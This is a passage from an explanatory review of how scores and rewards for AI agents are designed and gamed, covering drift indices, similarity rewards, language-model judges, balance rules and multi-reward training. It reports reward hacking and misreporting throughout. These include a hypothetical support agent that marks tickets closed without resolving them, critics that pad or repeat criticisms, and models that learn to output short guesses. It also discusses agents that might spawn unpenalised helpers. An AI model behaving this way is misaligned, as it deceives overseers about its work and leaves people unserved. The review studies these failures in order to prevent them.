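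*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a broader measure, the Agent Stability Index, for groups of cooperating agents. The index has twelve parts in four categories: consistency of responses (weight 0.30), use of tools (0.25), coordination between agents (0.25) and behavioural boundaries (0.20). Each category is the average of three parts, so the cosine similarity of outputs over time, one of the consistency parts, has a weight of 0.10. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. An alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

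Rath reports that, across 847 simulated workflows, agents with a low index completed 50.6% of their tasks, against 87.3% for stable ones. The index would be a useful warning if this held for real agents. But the simulation's own parameters determined which outputs counted as correct, so the link between drift and failure may reflect how Rath built the simulation. Rath also suspects that the embedding-based part of the index is less sensitive to subtle changes in meaning than a person would be.

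Neither index can show that the baseline was right, a limitation that Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the support agent closes tickets without reading them from its first day. The Goal Drift Index stays near 0 as long as the agent's reports stay the same. The Agent Stability Index includes the rate at which people have to step in, with a weight of about 0.07, but that rate would not rise until someone noticed the unread tickets. If the agent later began to do the work properly, both indices would worsen.

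### Scoring the goal from actions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured drift without comparing any texts. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The researchers had sorted the shares beforehand into those that served this goal and those that served a competing one, such as maximising profit. For each run they calculated

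φ = money invested in shares that serve the goal / money available to invest

and subtracted φ from its value in a baseline run, in which the same agent had the same goal but faced no pressure to abandon it. If the agent puts 80% of its money into suitable shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift through action is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A negative result counts as 0.

An agent can also drift by failing to act. In some runs it had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. By the time it switched back, it owned many polluting companies. Drift through inaction is the share of the portfolio those companies still make up at the end, minus their share in the baseline run.

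The pressure came from messages such as emails from dissatisfied investors, which argued for the competing goal but never ordered the agent to adopt it. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift through action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 across four models with the emissions goal, and from 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to pursue its one goal and ignore the other, reduced drift significantly for every model.

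Changing goals was harder, even with the forceful prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs. In the runs without investor pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares after the change. But the longer it had pursued profit, the more it failed to sell the wrong ones, which a score based on purchases alone would not have measured.

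Arike and colleagues also asked the agents at the end which goal they were following. The models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal, so comparing the stated goal with the assigned one would have led to the same conclusion here as examining the trades. However, the experiment did not reward agents for stating the right goal. If a score rewarded this, an agent could learn to state the right goal regardless of what it was buying.

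An agent that ignores half its goal in both runs has a drift of 0, so φ needs checking as well as the difference between runs. Few real jobs divide into right and wrong purchases as neatly as this one. Arike and colleagues found that the environment was too easy to give a reliable measure of drift in their best agent, and they advise against using it to compare future models. The principle is easier to apply to other jobs than the test is. On the support desk, a designer could compare the share of owed refunds that have reached customers with the share the company wanted.

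### Training on similarity

Similarity is useful as a training signal because it gives partial credit, so a weak model's attempts differ in score even when none is exactly right. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, trained small GPT-2 models on five simple tasks, such as naming antonyms and copying text. The reward was the cosine similarity between the small model's answer and a much stronger model's answer. This reward rose on all five tasks, while a reward for exact matches stayed near zero.

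That is good evidence that similarity gives the model something to learn from, but weak evidence that the model learned the tasks, because the results are only the reward itself and measures of the training process. In one task, turning a positive sentence into a negative one, the reward quickly rose to about 0.4 and stayed there while the variety of the model's outputs collapsed. The model may have found a single formula that scored tolerably on everything. Plashchinsky warns that generic or templated answers can score well.

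In a larger experiment, *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. After briefly training it on 5,000 example translations, they rewarded it for cosine similarity to reference translations. They computed similarity with an embedding model they had specially trained on Tibetan and Chinese sentence pairs. Similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.72. BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. Since BLEU was not part of the reward, its rise suggests that the translations really improved.

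Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate all the reference translations. It translated better than the model rewarded for similarity, scoring higher on both BLEU (0.60) and similarity itself (0.83). But it lost more of its general ability, scoring 41.8 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 47.0 for the similarity-trained model. In a second task, writing Tibetan headlines, a language model judge preferred the similarity-trained model's headlines in 51.2% of comparisons and the imitation-trained model's in 35.1%. A headline can be good in many ways, so closeness of meaning may be a fairer standard for headlines than imitation.

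The embedding model covered both Tibetan and Chinese and placed a sentence near its translation, so an output that mixed the two languages could still score well. Without a penalty for mixing, the language model often produced such outputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second part to the reward, a simple check of the script, which an output in the wrong language would fail even if its meaning was right.

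Adding a similarity reward can also push a model towards one way of solving a problem at the expense of correct solutions. In the Prolog experiment, Mellgren and colleagues tried adding rewards for resembling the reference program in meaning and in the names it used. The effect varied with the instructions the model received:

| Instructions in the prompt | Accuracy without and with the similarity rewards | Similarity without and with them |
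|---|---|---|
| Minimal template | 85.3% → 84.5% | 2.1% → 20.0% |
| Fixed layout with numbered steps | 89.9% → 84.5% | 8.3% → 32.0% |
| Every number as a named fact | 66.9% → 73.6% | 59.7% → 62.1% |
| Review of the reasoning before answering | 88.5% → 88.3% | 2.9% → 2.9% |

With the fixed layout, which had produced the most accurate version, similarity almost quadrupled but accuracy fell by more than five points. Accuracy rose where the model already wrote programs much like the references. The similarity rewards seem to have helped when they encouraged a method the model was already using, though four prompts are too few to establish this.

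### A critic that learned to over-criticise

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a similarity reward that both helped and failed. Wang and colleagues trained a critic, a model that reads two answers to a question, writes a critique and picks the better answer. With only two options, a critic can pick correctly for bad reasons. The critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled one written by a person.

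They did not use cosine similarity. A language model listed the points in each critique and matched them, which gives three possible measures:

- Precision is the share of the critic's points that the person also made.
- Recall is the share of the person's points that the critic also made.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

At first Wang and colleagues rewarded recall. The critic learned to produce too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its results on independent tests got worse. Extra criticisms cannot lower recall. If the person made two criticisms, a critic that lists twenty, including those two, has perfect recall, although its precision is only 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18.

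F1 removes the advantage of listing everything, but after long training the critic learned to exploit the reward by repeating identical criticisms, presumably because each repetition of a matching point counted as another match. The similarity reward went up, but the responses became very long and the critic picked the right answer less often. Wang and colleagues responded by prompting the language model that did the matching to check for repetition first.

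The method worked when it used F1 and gave the similarity reward only for correct verdicts. The critic then averaged 0.648 across several benchmarks, compared with 0.616 for the same training without the similarity reward. When the researchers also gave the reward for wrong verdicts, the average was 0.628. Similarity to a human critique was evidently useful information, but the researchers found the exploits only because they had other measures to compare the similarity score with.

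### Language model judges

The program that matched points in the critiques was a simple kind of judge, a language model that assesses another model's output. More often, developers have a judge grade the output directly, giving it the goal and sometimes a reference answer or a list of criteria. A judge captures much more about similarity than the angle between embeddings does. It can recognise that a negated sentence contradicts the original and accept a correct solution that looks nothing like the reference.

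A reference still helps. On 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect, Wang and colleagues compared a judge's direct opinion with a match against the main points of a human critique:

| Model | Accuracy of direct judgement | Accuracy of matching to a human critique (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

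The sample is small, but the difference is large for all three models. Recognising that two critiques make the same point is probably easier than working out unaided whether the point is right.

Judges also have preferences that their instructions do not mention. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to compare models' responses on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and then to give an overall verdict. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These figures do not prove that style decided the verdicts, because a good response may well be both correct and well written.

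A second experiment gets closer to the cause. Feuer and colleagues altered one model's responses in a single respect at a time and had a judge score them again:

| Change to every response | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The rewrites for tone and length were supposed to leave the factual claims alone, so an important error lowered the score far less than an unpleasant manner did. Some of this preference for a pleasant manner may come from people. Feuer and colleagues compared the rankings of eight models on a popular judge-based benchmark with rankings from other sources. The judge's ranking correlated at 0.81 with one based on people's votes, but only at 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of tests that have known answers. The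 vote-based ranking correlated at 0.68 and 0.65 with the same two collections, so it also differed from them, though less.

These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may well be stricter about facts. But even a more capable judge depends on the evidence in its prompt, and the support agent's closing report alone doesn't establish whether a customer has received a refund.

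## What balance terms reward

The idle agent got the maximum score on the support desk's balance term, B, because it neglected all three queues equally. Designers who ask for balance seldom want this. The word can mean at least three things, and each needs its own formula.

### Three meanings of balance

Suppose an agent serves several objectives, and x_i is its result on objective i.

**Evenness** means that the results should lie close together, whatever their level. The simplest formula penalises the spread:

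B = −(highest x_i − lowest x_i)

**A target range** means that each result should stay within a band, neither too low nor too high. Biologists call this homeostasis when a body does it, for example with its temperature. If t_i is the target and h_i is how far the result may stray without penalty, then

B = −Σ max(0, |x_i − t_i| − h_i)²

A graph of B against one result looks like an upside-down U with a flat top. Because deviations are squared, one large deviation lowers B more than several small ones with the same total. A result 4 units outside its band lowers B by 16, while two results that are each 2 units outside lower it by 8 in total.

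**Diminishing returns** mean that more is always better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Economists call such a function concave, and a sum of natural logarithms is a common example:

B = Σ ln x_i

Going from 1 to 2 adds as much to this sum as going from 9 to 18, because both double the result.

Two other rules are common. The minimum counts only the worst result. It suits objectives that are useless without each other, like left and right shoes, because nine left shoes and one right shoe make one pair. The geometric mean multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root.

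Here are all five rules, and the plain sum, for three pairs of results. The target range is 4 to 6.

| Rule | (9, 1) | (5, 5) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Spread penalty | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Target range | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.20 | 3.22 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The plain sum gives (9, 1) and (5, 5) the same score. Every balance rule scores (5, 5) higher than (9, 1), but the spread penalty gives (1, 1) the same top score as (5, 5). It therefore ranks (1, 1) above (9, 1), although (1, 1) is worse on one objective and no better on the other. The minimum and the target range score (9, 1) and (1, 1) equally, the minimum because the lowest value in both pairs is 1, and the target range because 9 is above the range. Only the logarithms and the geometric mean rank the pairs as most designers would want when more is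 better, with (5, 5) first, (9, 1) second and (1, 1) last.

The sum of logarithms and the geometric mean always rank results in the same order, since the geometric mean is the exponential of the sum of logarithms divided by n, but they behave differently inside a composite. If the share of tickets closed in one queue falls to 0.001, its logarithm is −6.9. At a weight of 0.2, this lowers the score by 1.4, which is more than the whole range of the support desk's score. The geometric mean of shares stays between 0 and 1, so it fits the general form better. However, a zero on one objective makes the whole term zero, however good the other results are.

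### Equal failure

The spread penalty can also reward an agent for doing less. Suppose the full-work agent closes 90%, 75% and 60% of the tickets in its three queues, which gives the B of 0.70 in the original example. If it stops at 60% in every queue, B rises to 1, which adds 0.06 to the score, and the cost term improves too. Many customers are worse off because the agent closes fewer tickets in two of the queues, and no customer benefits.

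Moral philosophers have argued about the same problem for decades. In *Equality or priority*, Parfit (1991) raised what is now called the levelling-down objection against the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, making better-off people as badly off as everyone else is in one respect an improvement, even if it benefits nobody. Most people find that hard to accept.

Moderate egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several, and that levelling down always makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this defence because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, however, argues that egalitarians can resist the objection without seriously revising their view.

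The moderate defence works better for a score than for a moral theory, because an agent responds to the total and not to what each term implies. Suppose a score is the average of two results minus λ times the gap between them. Lowering the better result by 1 lowers the average by 0.5 and reduces the penalty by λ, so levelling down raises the score only if λ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the score equals the minimum, so for two objectives the minimum is the harshest spread penalty that never rewards levelling down. The support desk's score lacks this protection because it has no term for the average share of tickets closed. Even a score with such a term can fail if a cost term rewards the agent for skipping work.

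Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. On this view, equality has no value in itself. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) discusses a case in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb, where the first child would flourish, or to a city, where the second could get special treatment. The first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city, but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second.

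A sum of logarithms is a numerical version of this view. Moving a unit from a better result to a worse one raises the sum, as long as the gap between them ends up smaller than it was. Taking a unit from anyone without giving it to someone else always lowers the sum. The formula also fixes how much priority the worse off receive. An extra unit for someone at 1 is worth as much as nine extra units for someone at 9. A designer may want more or less priority than that, and the mathematics does not determine the right amount.

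### The case for concave and bounded objectives

Roland Pihlakas and several colleagues argue that AI developers should use these shapes far more often. They mainly criticise the weighted sum of raw results. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two objectives with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Under a weighted sum, the best choice is to put all 10 units into the first objective, because each unit earns slightly more there than in the second, no matter how many the agent has already spent on it. Economists call this a corner solution. If the score instead uses the logarithm of each result, the best split is 5.1 and 4.9, in proportion to the weights. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) point out in *BioBlue* that adding results directly is appropriate only when one objective is a perfect substitute for the other.

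In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta assign diminishing returns to open-ended resources such as money, which an agent can usefully store. They assign target ranges to needs such as food or warmth, where an excess harms what the agent was supposed to promote. A target range also gives the agent a point at which to stop, so it has less reason to take extreme measures for one objective.

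Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several concave functions on simple agents that learn by trial and error in small grid worlds. The most successful, called SFELLA, transforms each result x before adding them up:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Gains have diminishing returns, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size. Making up for a loss of 1 unit on one objective takes a gain of about 4.6 units on another. A loss of 2 units takes a gain of about 594, and a loss of 3 takes nearly 200 million. The agent will therefore hardly ever accept a large loss on one objective to improve another.

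In four of the worlds, the agent had a main task and a second objective that penalised side effects. Smith and colleagues scored the agent on a measure it never received, which deducted further points for damage left at the end, such as a bottle on the floor or a box stuck in a corner. They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a threshold rule, under which the agent first brings the side-effect objective up to a set level and then pursues the task. The figures are averages over all of training, and higher is better.

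| World | Plain sum | Threshold rule | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying bottles that break | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| Carrying bottles that don't break | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Passing through doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Pushing a box out of the way | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |

SFELLA beat the plain sum in three worlds and the threshold rule in three, but it did very badly in the box world. The choice of units seems to have mattered as much as the choice of rule. Multiplying the side-effect penalty by 10 raised SFELLA's score in the box world to 10.92. Multiplying it by 100 in the world with breakable bottles lowered SFELLA's score to −3.49, while the plain sum scored 6.05. SFELLA suits results that mostly lie between −3 and 3, and outside that range the exponential can outweigh everything else. A designer who replaces a weighted sum with a concave one still has to choose scales,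 and mistakes may do more harm.

A separate experiment is more relevant to runaway behaviour. The agent needed both food and drink, and collecting either one used up some of the other. With a plain sum, it collected only one resource to avoid the penalty for moving between them. With SFELLA or an older function called MORE, it collected some of each. The researchers then added gold, which never ran down. Under MORE, which caps the value of gains, the agent visited the gold less often once its value passed a certain point. Under SFELLA, which has no cap, it gathered much more gold and a little less food and drink.

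This is fairly good evidence that a concave score can keep a simple learner from pursuing one objective alone, but weaker evidence about Goodhart's law. Smith and colleagues suggest that each measure would come under less pressure if the score combined several loosely related measures and none could dominate it, but they say they did not test this.

They also describe a problem with strict balance, which they call decision paralysis. If a score depends mainly on the worst result and there are dozens of objectives, almost any action will make something worse, so doing nothing scores best. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the balance rule excludes the action with the highest plain sum and no other usable plan exists. That seems sensible if conflicts are rare, but an agent with dozens of objectives might have to ask constantly.

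### Being certain of staying in range

A target range limits how much of something an agent wants, but not how hard it will work to be sure of having it. Imagine an agent whose only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It has no use for the 101st. But someone might steal a paperclip, so the agent expects a penalty of

(1 − p)·L

where p is the probability that the count stays at 100 and L is the penalty if it changes. A lock raises p, a guard raises it further, and a fortress further still. Since p never quite reaches 1, there is always more to do. On the support desk, an agent with orders to keep between 10 and 30 tickets open in each queue could take the contact form offline whenever a queue was nearly full.

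The usual reply is that the agent should have other objectives too. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% saves 0.009·L, and raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% saves only a tenth as much. If each step takes about the same time and materials, the agent soon scores higher by working on another objective. This works only if the score counts the time and materials used. An agent penalised for effort might start a second program that has no such penalty and leave it to build the fortress. Defenders of this approach would count the second program's spending and side effects as the agent's own, which is right in principle but requires a way to measure them.

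A designer could instead tell the agent to act only when it predicts that a result will probably leave its range, and to rest otherwise. Such an agent has no reason to reduce a risk that is already small. Sceptics doubt that it would do well on long, difficult projects, and they expect competition to favour agents that plan further ahead. Both sides argue mostly about hypothetical agents.

The objection holds against a single target range. An agent with that goal has no reason to accumulate a surplus, but it still has a reason to seek certainty that it is within the range. The objection is less persuasive against a score with several objectives and a good measure of cost.

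### BioBlue

These arguments concern what the best behaviour is under a given score. A language model that reads its scores in a prompt may not find that behaviour or keep to it. BioBlue, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose first published in September 2025 and revised in February 2026, tests whether models can keep simple quantities in balance over a long run. There are four environments:

- **Sustainability:** The model decides how many potatoes to harvest at each step. The more it leaves, the more grow back, up to a limit.
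- **One target:** The model decides how much to consume to keep one internal level near its target while random changes push it up or down. It cannot lower the level itself, so when the level is too high it has to wait.
- **Two targets:** The same task with two independent levels, each with a target of 100.
- **Two harvests:** The model divides up to 10 units per step between two resources, and the reward for each resource shrinks as its total grows.

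The researchers ran ten trials of 100 steps with each of two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. After every step, the model received its reward for each objective as text, with no total. It could also read the whole history of the run. The prompt contained the rules and instructions to learn from what happened and aim for the best rewards.

With one target, both models mostly succeeded, even when they had to wait. Managing the potatoes was harder. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too many, which slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini rightly let the stock grow at first, but then harvested too little. In one run it kept repeating the sequence two, three, four long after the stock had reached its limit.

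With two objectives, some runs went well to the end, but others went badly wrong after a good start. These are four of the failures:

| Environment and model | At first | Later | After step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, GPT-4o mini | Both levels near target for about 40 steps | Kept adding to B when it was already too high | A 5 above target, B 227 above |
| Two targets, GPT-4o mini | Both levels near target for 7 steps | Added more and more to B, up to 325 units in one step | A 3 above target, B 10,978 above |
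| Two harvests, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Fairly even split | All 10 units to A from step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Two harvests with a hint, GPT-4o mini | Even split | All 10 units to B from step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

In the second run, level B climbed past 10,000, but the model had evidently not forgotten how the task worked, because it kept level A within 10 units of its target at every step the paper prints. In the third run, the resource totals averaged 615, but their geometric mean was only 407. An even split, with 615 of each resource, would have raised the geometric mean to 615 without changing the average.

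In the last row, the prompt included a one-sentence hint that balancing the totals is beneficial. Pihlakas and colleagues report that the hint helped notably but did not prevent every failure, and that models seldom recovered once they began to favour one objective.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the failures resemble specification gaming, also called reward hacking, but are not true examples of it. An agent that games a score earns more by doing something the designer did not want, as with empty closure on the support desk. In BioBlue, the behaviour that earns the most reward is the behaviour the designers want, and a model that drives a level 10,978 units above its target loses reward. The fault lies in how the model acted on the scores, so a better formula would not have corrected it.

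One of the researchers' explanations is that training taught the models to treat rewards as a weighted sum, in which neglecting an objective can be a good strategy. This could account for the lopsided harvests but fits the two-target failures poorly, because the levels were independent and no positive weights would make it worthwhile to push one far above its target. Another explanation is that a model increasingly copies the pattern of its recent actions and pays less attention to the instructions. In the run that ended at 10,978, the model added 15 units to B, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, which looks very much like continuing a number series. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours the second explanation, but calls it an open question why the problem appears only with more than one objective.

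BioBlue presents runs chosen to illustrate types of failure and gives no overall failure rate, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were, though the logs have been released. There is a good reason not to average the runs, since the failures begin at different steps and a run that favours A would cancel out one that favours B, but a count of failed trials would have avoided both problems. The models only read the rewards and were not trained on these tasks. BioBlue recommends training on concave rewards, but leaves open whether that would work.

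Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. Three Laws, the research collective behind BioBlue, had posted no rerun on newer models by July 2026, and nobody else seems to have published one. The closest recent evidence comes from *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents in a long grid game with unreliable information and changing conditions. Without being told to optimise for efficiency or score, the agents traded off finishing the game against taking fewer steps and avoiding penalties. That suggests some sensitivity to several objectives at once, but the game did not test whether agents can keep a quantity within a range.

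### Balance among the things measured

A better rule for B repairs part of the support desk's score. Suppose B becomes the lowest share of tickets marked closed in any queue, with the weights unchanged. B is then 60% for the full-work agent and 0% for the agent that works on one queue, because that agent closes no tickets in the others.

| Behaviour | S with the gap between queues | S with the minimum |
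|---|---|---|
| Full work | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| One queue only | 0.265 | 0.225 |
| Idle | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Empty closure | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The idle agent no longer gets credit for treating every queue equally badly. An agent that closes items without resolving them still gets the full score. The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms would also give that agent the highest possible value, because all these rules are calculated from a status that the agent sets itself.

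Even when the numbers are accurate, a balance term can miss unequal treatment within the queues. If the agent resolves half the tickets in each queue, the queues are perfectly balanced, but it may have resolved only the tickets written in English, or only the easy ones, and left the same groups of customers waiting in all three queues. To detect this, the designer would have to think of balancing language or difficulty and record it for every ticket. Customers who could not find the contact form have no ticket, so they would not appear in any of the shares.

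## Combining the terms into one number

A better balance rule lowered the idle agent in the support desk's ranking but left empty closure at the top. The designer can also change the weights, which set how much of one term makes up for a loss in another. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, because doubling all three doubles every score.

Under the original balance rule, full work has 0.70 more goal similarity than idling, but it uses 0.60 more of the budget and has 0.30 less balance. It therefore scores higher when

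0.70·w_G > 0.60·w_C + 0.30·w_B

With the current weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.24. If the designer raised w_C to 0.5, the right side would be 0.36, and doing nothing would score higher than doing the job. A designer who notices this can fix it by lowering the weight on cost.

No such fix exists for empty closure, because it beats full work on all three terms. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one, and no set of positive weights can put the dominated option ahead. A negative weight could, but rewarding an agent for using tokens gives it a reason to waste them.

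Some developers state how much of one measurement they would trade for another. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) searches for better harnesses, the programs that build a language model's prompts and process its outputs. Its score weights accuracy and safety equally and treats a saving of 1,000 tokens as equal to one percentage point of accuracy. Such trade-offs depend on the units of each measurement. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for users of the program-writing system AlphaEvolve, warns that a measurement with no upper limit will dominate one that lies between 0 and 1. It recommends dividing each measurement by its starting value before applying weights.

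A small change in a weight can also change behaviour abruptly. *Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) gives an example with five agents that share a limited resource. Each agent's score is (1 − λ) times its own result plus λ times the group's average. Once the resource is overloaded, taking another unit gains an agent 0.68 after its share of the penalty, but lowers the group's average by 0.12. Taking more raises an agent's score if (1 − λ)·0.68 is greater than λ·0.12, which is true when λ is below 0.85. In theory, a weight of 0.8 therefore produces a permanent overload and 0.9 prevents it. In simulations with five small language models, overload was common at low values of λ and fell sharply towards 0.85. The models only proposed amounts and a formula chose among them, so the simulations mainly confirm the arithmetic.

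### A term for whether the work got done

The support desk's score needs a measurement that is higher for full work than for empty closure. Suppose the company checks a random sample of tickets against payment records and customers' replies, neither of which the agent can edit. Let V be the share of these tickets found to be resolved. The designer can add V to the score, with a weight of 0.5 in this example, or multiply the score by V. The values of V are invented, like the rest of the example.

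| Behaviour | S | V | S + 0.5·V | V·S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full work | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.252 |
| One queue only | 0.265 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.066 |
| Idle | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Empty closure | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.013 |

Both versions rank full work first, but the sum does so only if the weight on V is above 0.44, and it still gives the idle agent 0.25 for resolving nothing. Multiplication needs no such weight, and it gives almost no credit for cheap or balanced behaviour that solves nobody's problem. Multiplication is a form of gating, which gives credit for secondary terms only when a primary condition is met.

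Multiplying S by V also causes a problem when S is negative, which can happen if an agent uses its whole budget and achieves little. A smaller V then brings the product closer to zero, so the agent would raise its score by resolving fewer tickets. Adding 0.3 to S before multiplying prevents this, because S can never fall below −0.3 and so the sum is never negative.

Google Cloud advises against multiplying measurements because the result can become too sensitive to small changes in a denominator. This is a good reason to avoid ratios such as accuracy divided by cost, but a weaker objection to V, which is a factor between 0 and 1 with nothing in the denominator.

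V is still a proxy. A payment record shows that a customer received a refund but not that the company owed it, so an agent that refunds everybody would score well. The check can also be wrong. If it counted customers who stop replying as satisfied, V for empty closure might rise above 0.38, and empty closure would win again even when the terms are multiplied.

### When the easier reward wins

Adding V also put full work first, but training on a sum can go wrong even when the sum includes the right measurement. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, which studies a primary reward, such as a correct answer, combined with an auxiliary reward that is easier to earn, such as a short answer.

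Their mathematical model has two rewards, each either earned or not, and three possible actions. One action earns nothing. The other two are a shortcut, such as a quick guess, and a real attempt:

| Action | Earns both | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Real attempt | η | (1 − η)·ρ | 0 | (1 − η)·(1 − ρ) |

An action satisfies both rewards with probability η. A real attempt that does not earn both succeeds with probability ρ. The shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward, but a real attempt sometimes earns nothing.

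The theorem covers symmetric rules, meaning those whose result stays the same if the two rewards swap places, as long as the result is higher with one reward than with none and at least as high with both as with one. An equally weighted sum is one example. If η and ρ are both below 1, training drives the probability of the shortcut to 1, even if the real attempt starts out much more likely.

The training method, GRPO, is a variant of REINFORCE. It takes a group of attempts at the same task and divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. The proof follows the average update, leaving out the luck of individual samples:

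1. The shortcut and the real attempt earn both rewards equally often, so these cases cancel out.
2. In the remaining cases, the shortcut always earns one reward, while the real attempt earns one with probability ρ and otherwise none. The shortcut's average score is higher by (1 − η)·(1 − ρ)·(f₁ − f₀), where f₁ is the score for one reward and f₀ the score for none.
3. Under GRPO, a higher score never gives an attempt a smaller push. The shortcut therefore gets a larger push on average than the real attempt, whatever the current mix of actions.
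4. The action that earns nothing dies out. The shortcut then grows at the expense of the real attempt until only the shortcut remains.

The shortcut's advantage can be small. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut averages 1.10 on a plain sum and the real attempt averages 1.01, but the shortcut receives the primary reward only 10% of the time, against 91% for the real attempt. In a calculation with these values, the real attempt became more common at first, before the shortcut took over.

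Li and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics problems. One auxiliary reward favoured answers under 200 tokens. Another, deliberately flawed, rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. The table gives pass@4, the share of unseen problems that a model solved at least once in four tries, for models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

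| Training score | Brevity, Qwen3-4B | Average tokens | Negative answers, Qwen3-4B | Negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

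Trained on the equal sum with the brevity reward, the model stopped working problems out and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. Its individual answers were correct 20.7% of the time and always short, for an average score of 0.60. The gated model would have averaged 0.57 on the same sum, because its answers were correct 43.8% of the time but short just 70.5% of the time.

The sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed for a different reason. The short guesses average 0.28 on that score, and the model trained on correctness alone would average 0.47, so the weights favoured the better model, but training still ended with the guesses. Li and colleagues point to hard problems that the model fails in every attempt. Suppose none of eight attempts is correct and two are short. The two short attempts then score the weight on brevity, and the other six score 0. Dividing by the standard deviation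 cancels the weight, so each short attempt lies 1.73 standard deviations above the average whether the weight is 0.1 or 0.001.

A small auxiliary weight did work in one case in the table, Qwen3-4B with negative answers. On the smaller model, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers, and a lower weight only delayed this outcome. Such a delay can be misleading, as it was in a run with a 30-billion-parameter model and an equally weighted sum. Accuracy kept up with correctness-only training for most of that run, then collapsed to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness-only training.

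The minimum worked well for the support desk's queues but badly here. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it gives no reward for a short, wrong answer. But it also gives none for a long, correct answer, so a model that starts with long solutions gets little reward for solving problems, while a short guess is rewarded whenever it happens to be correct. That is probably why the model ended up guessing.

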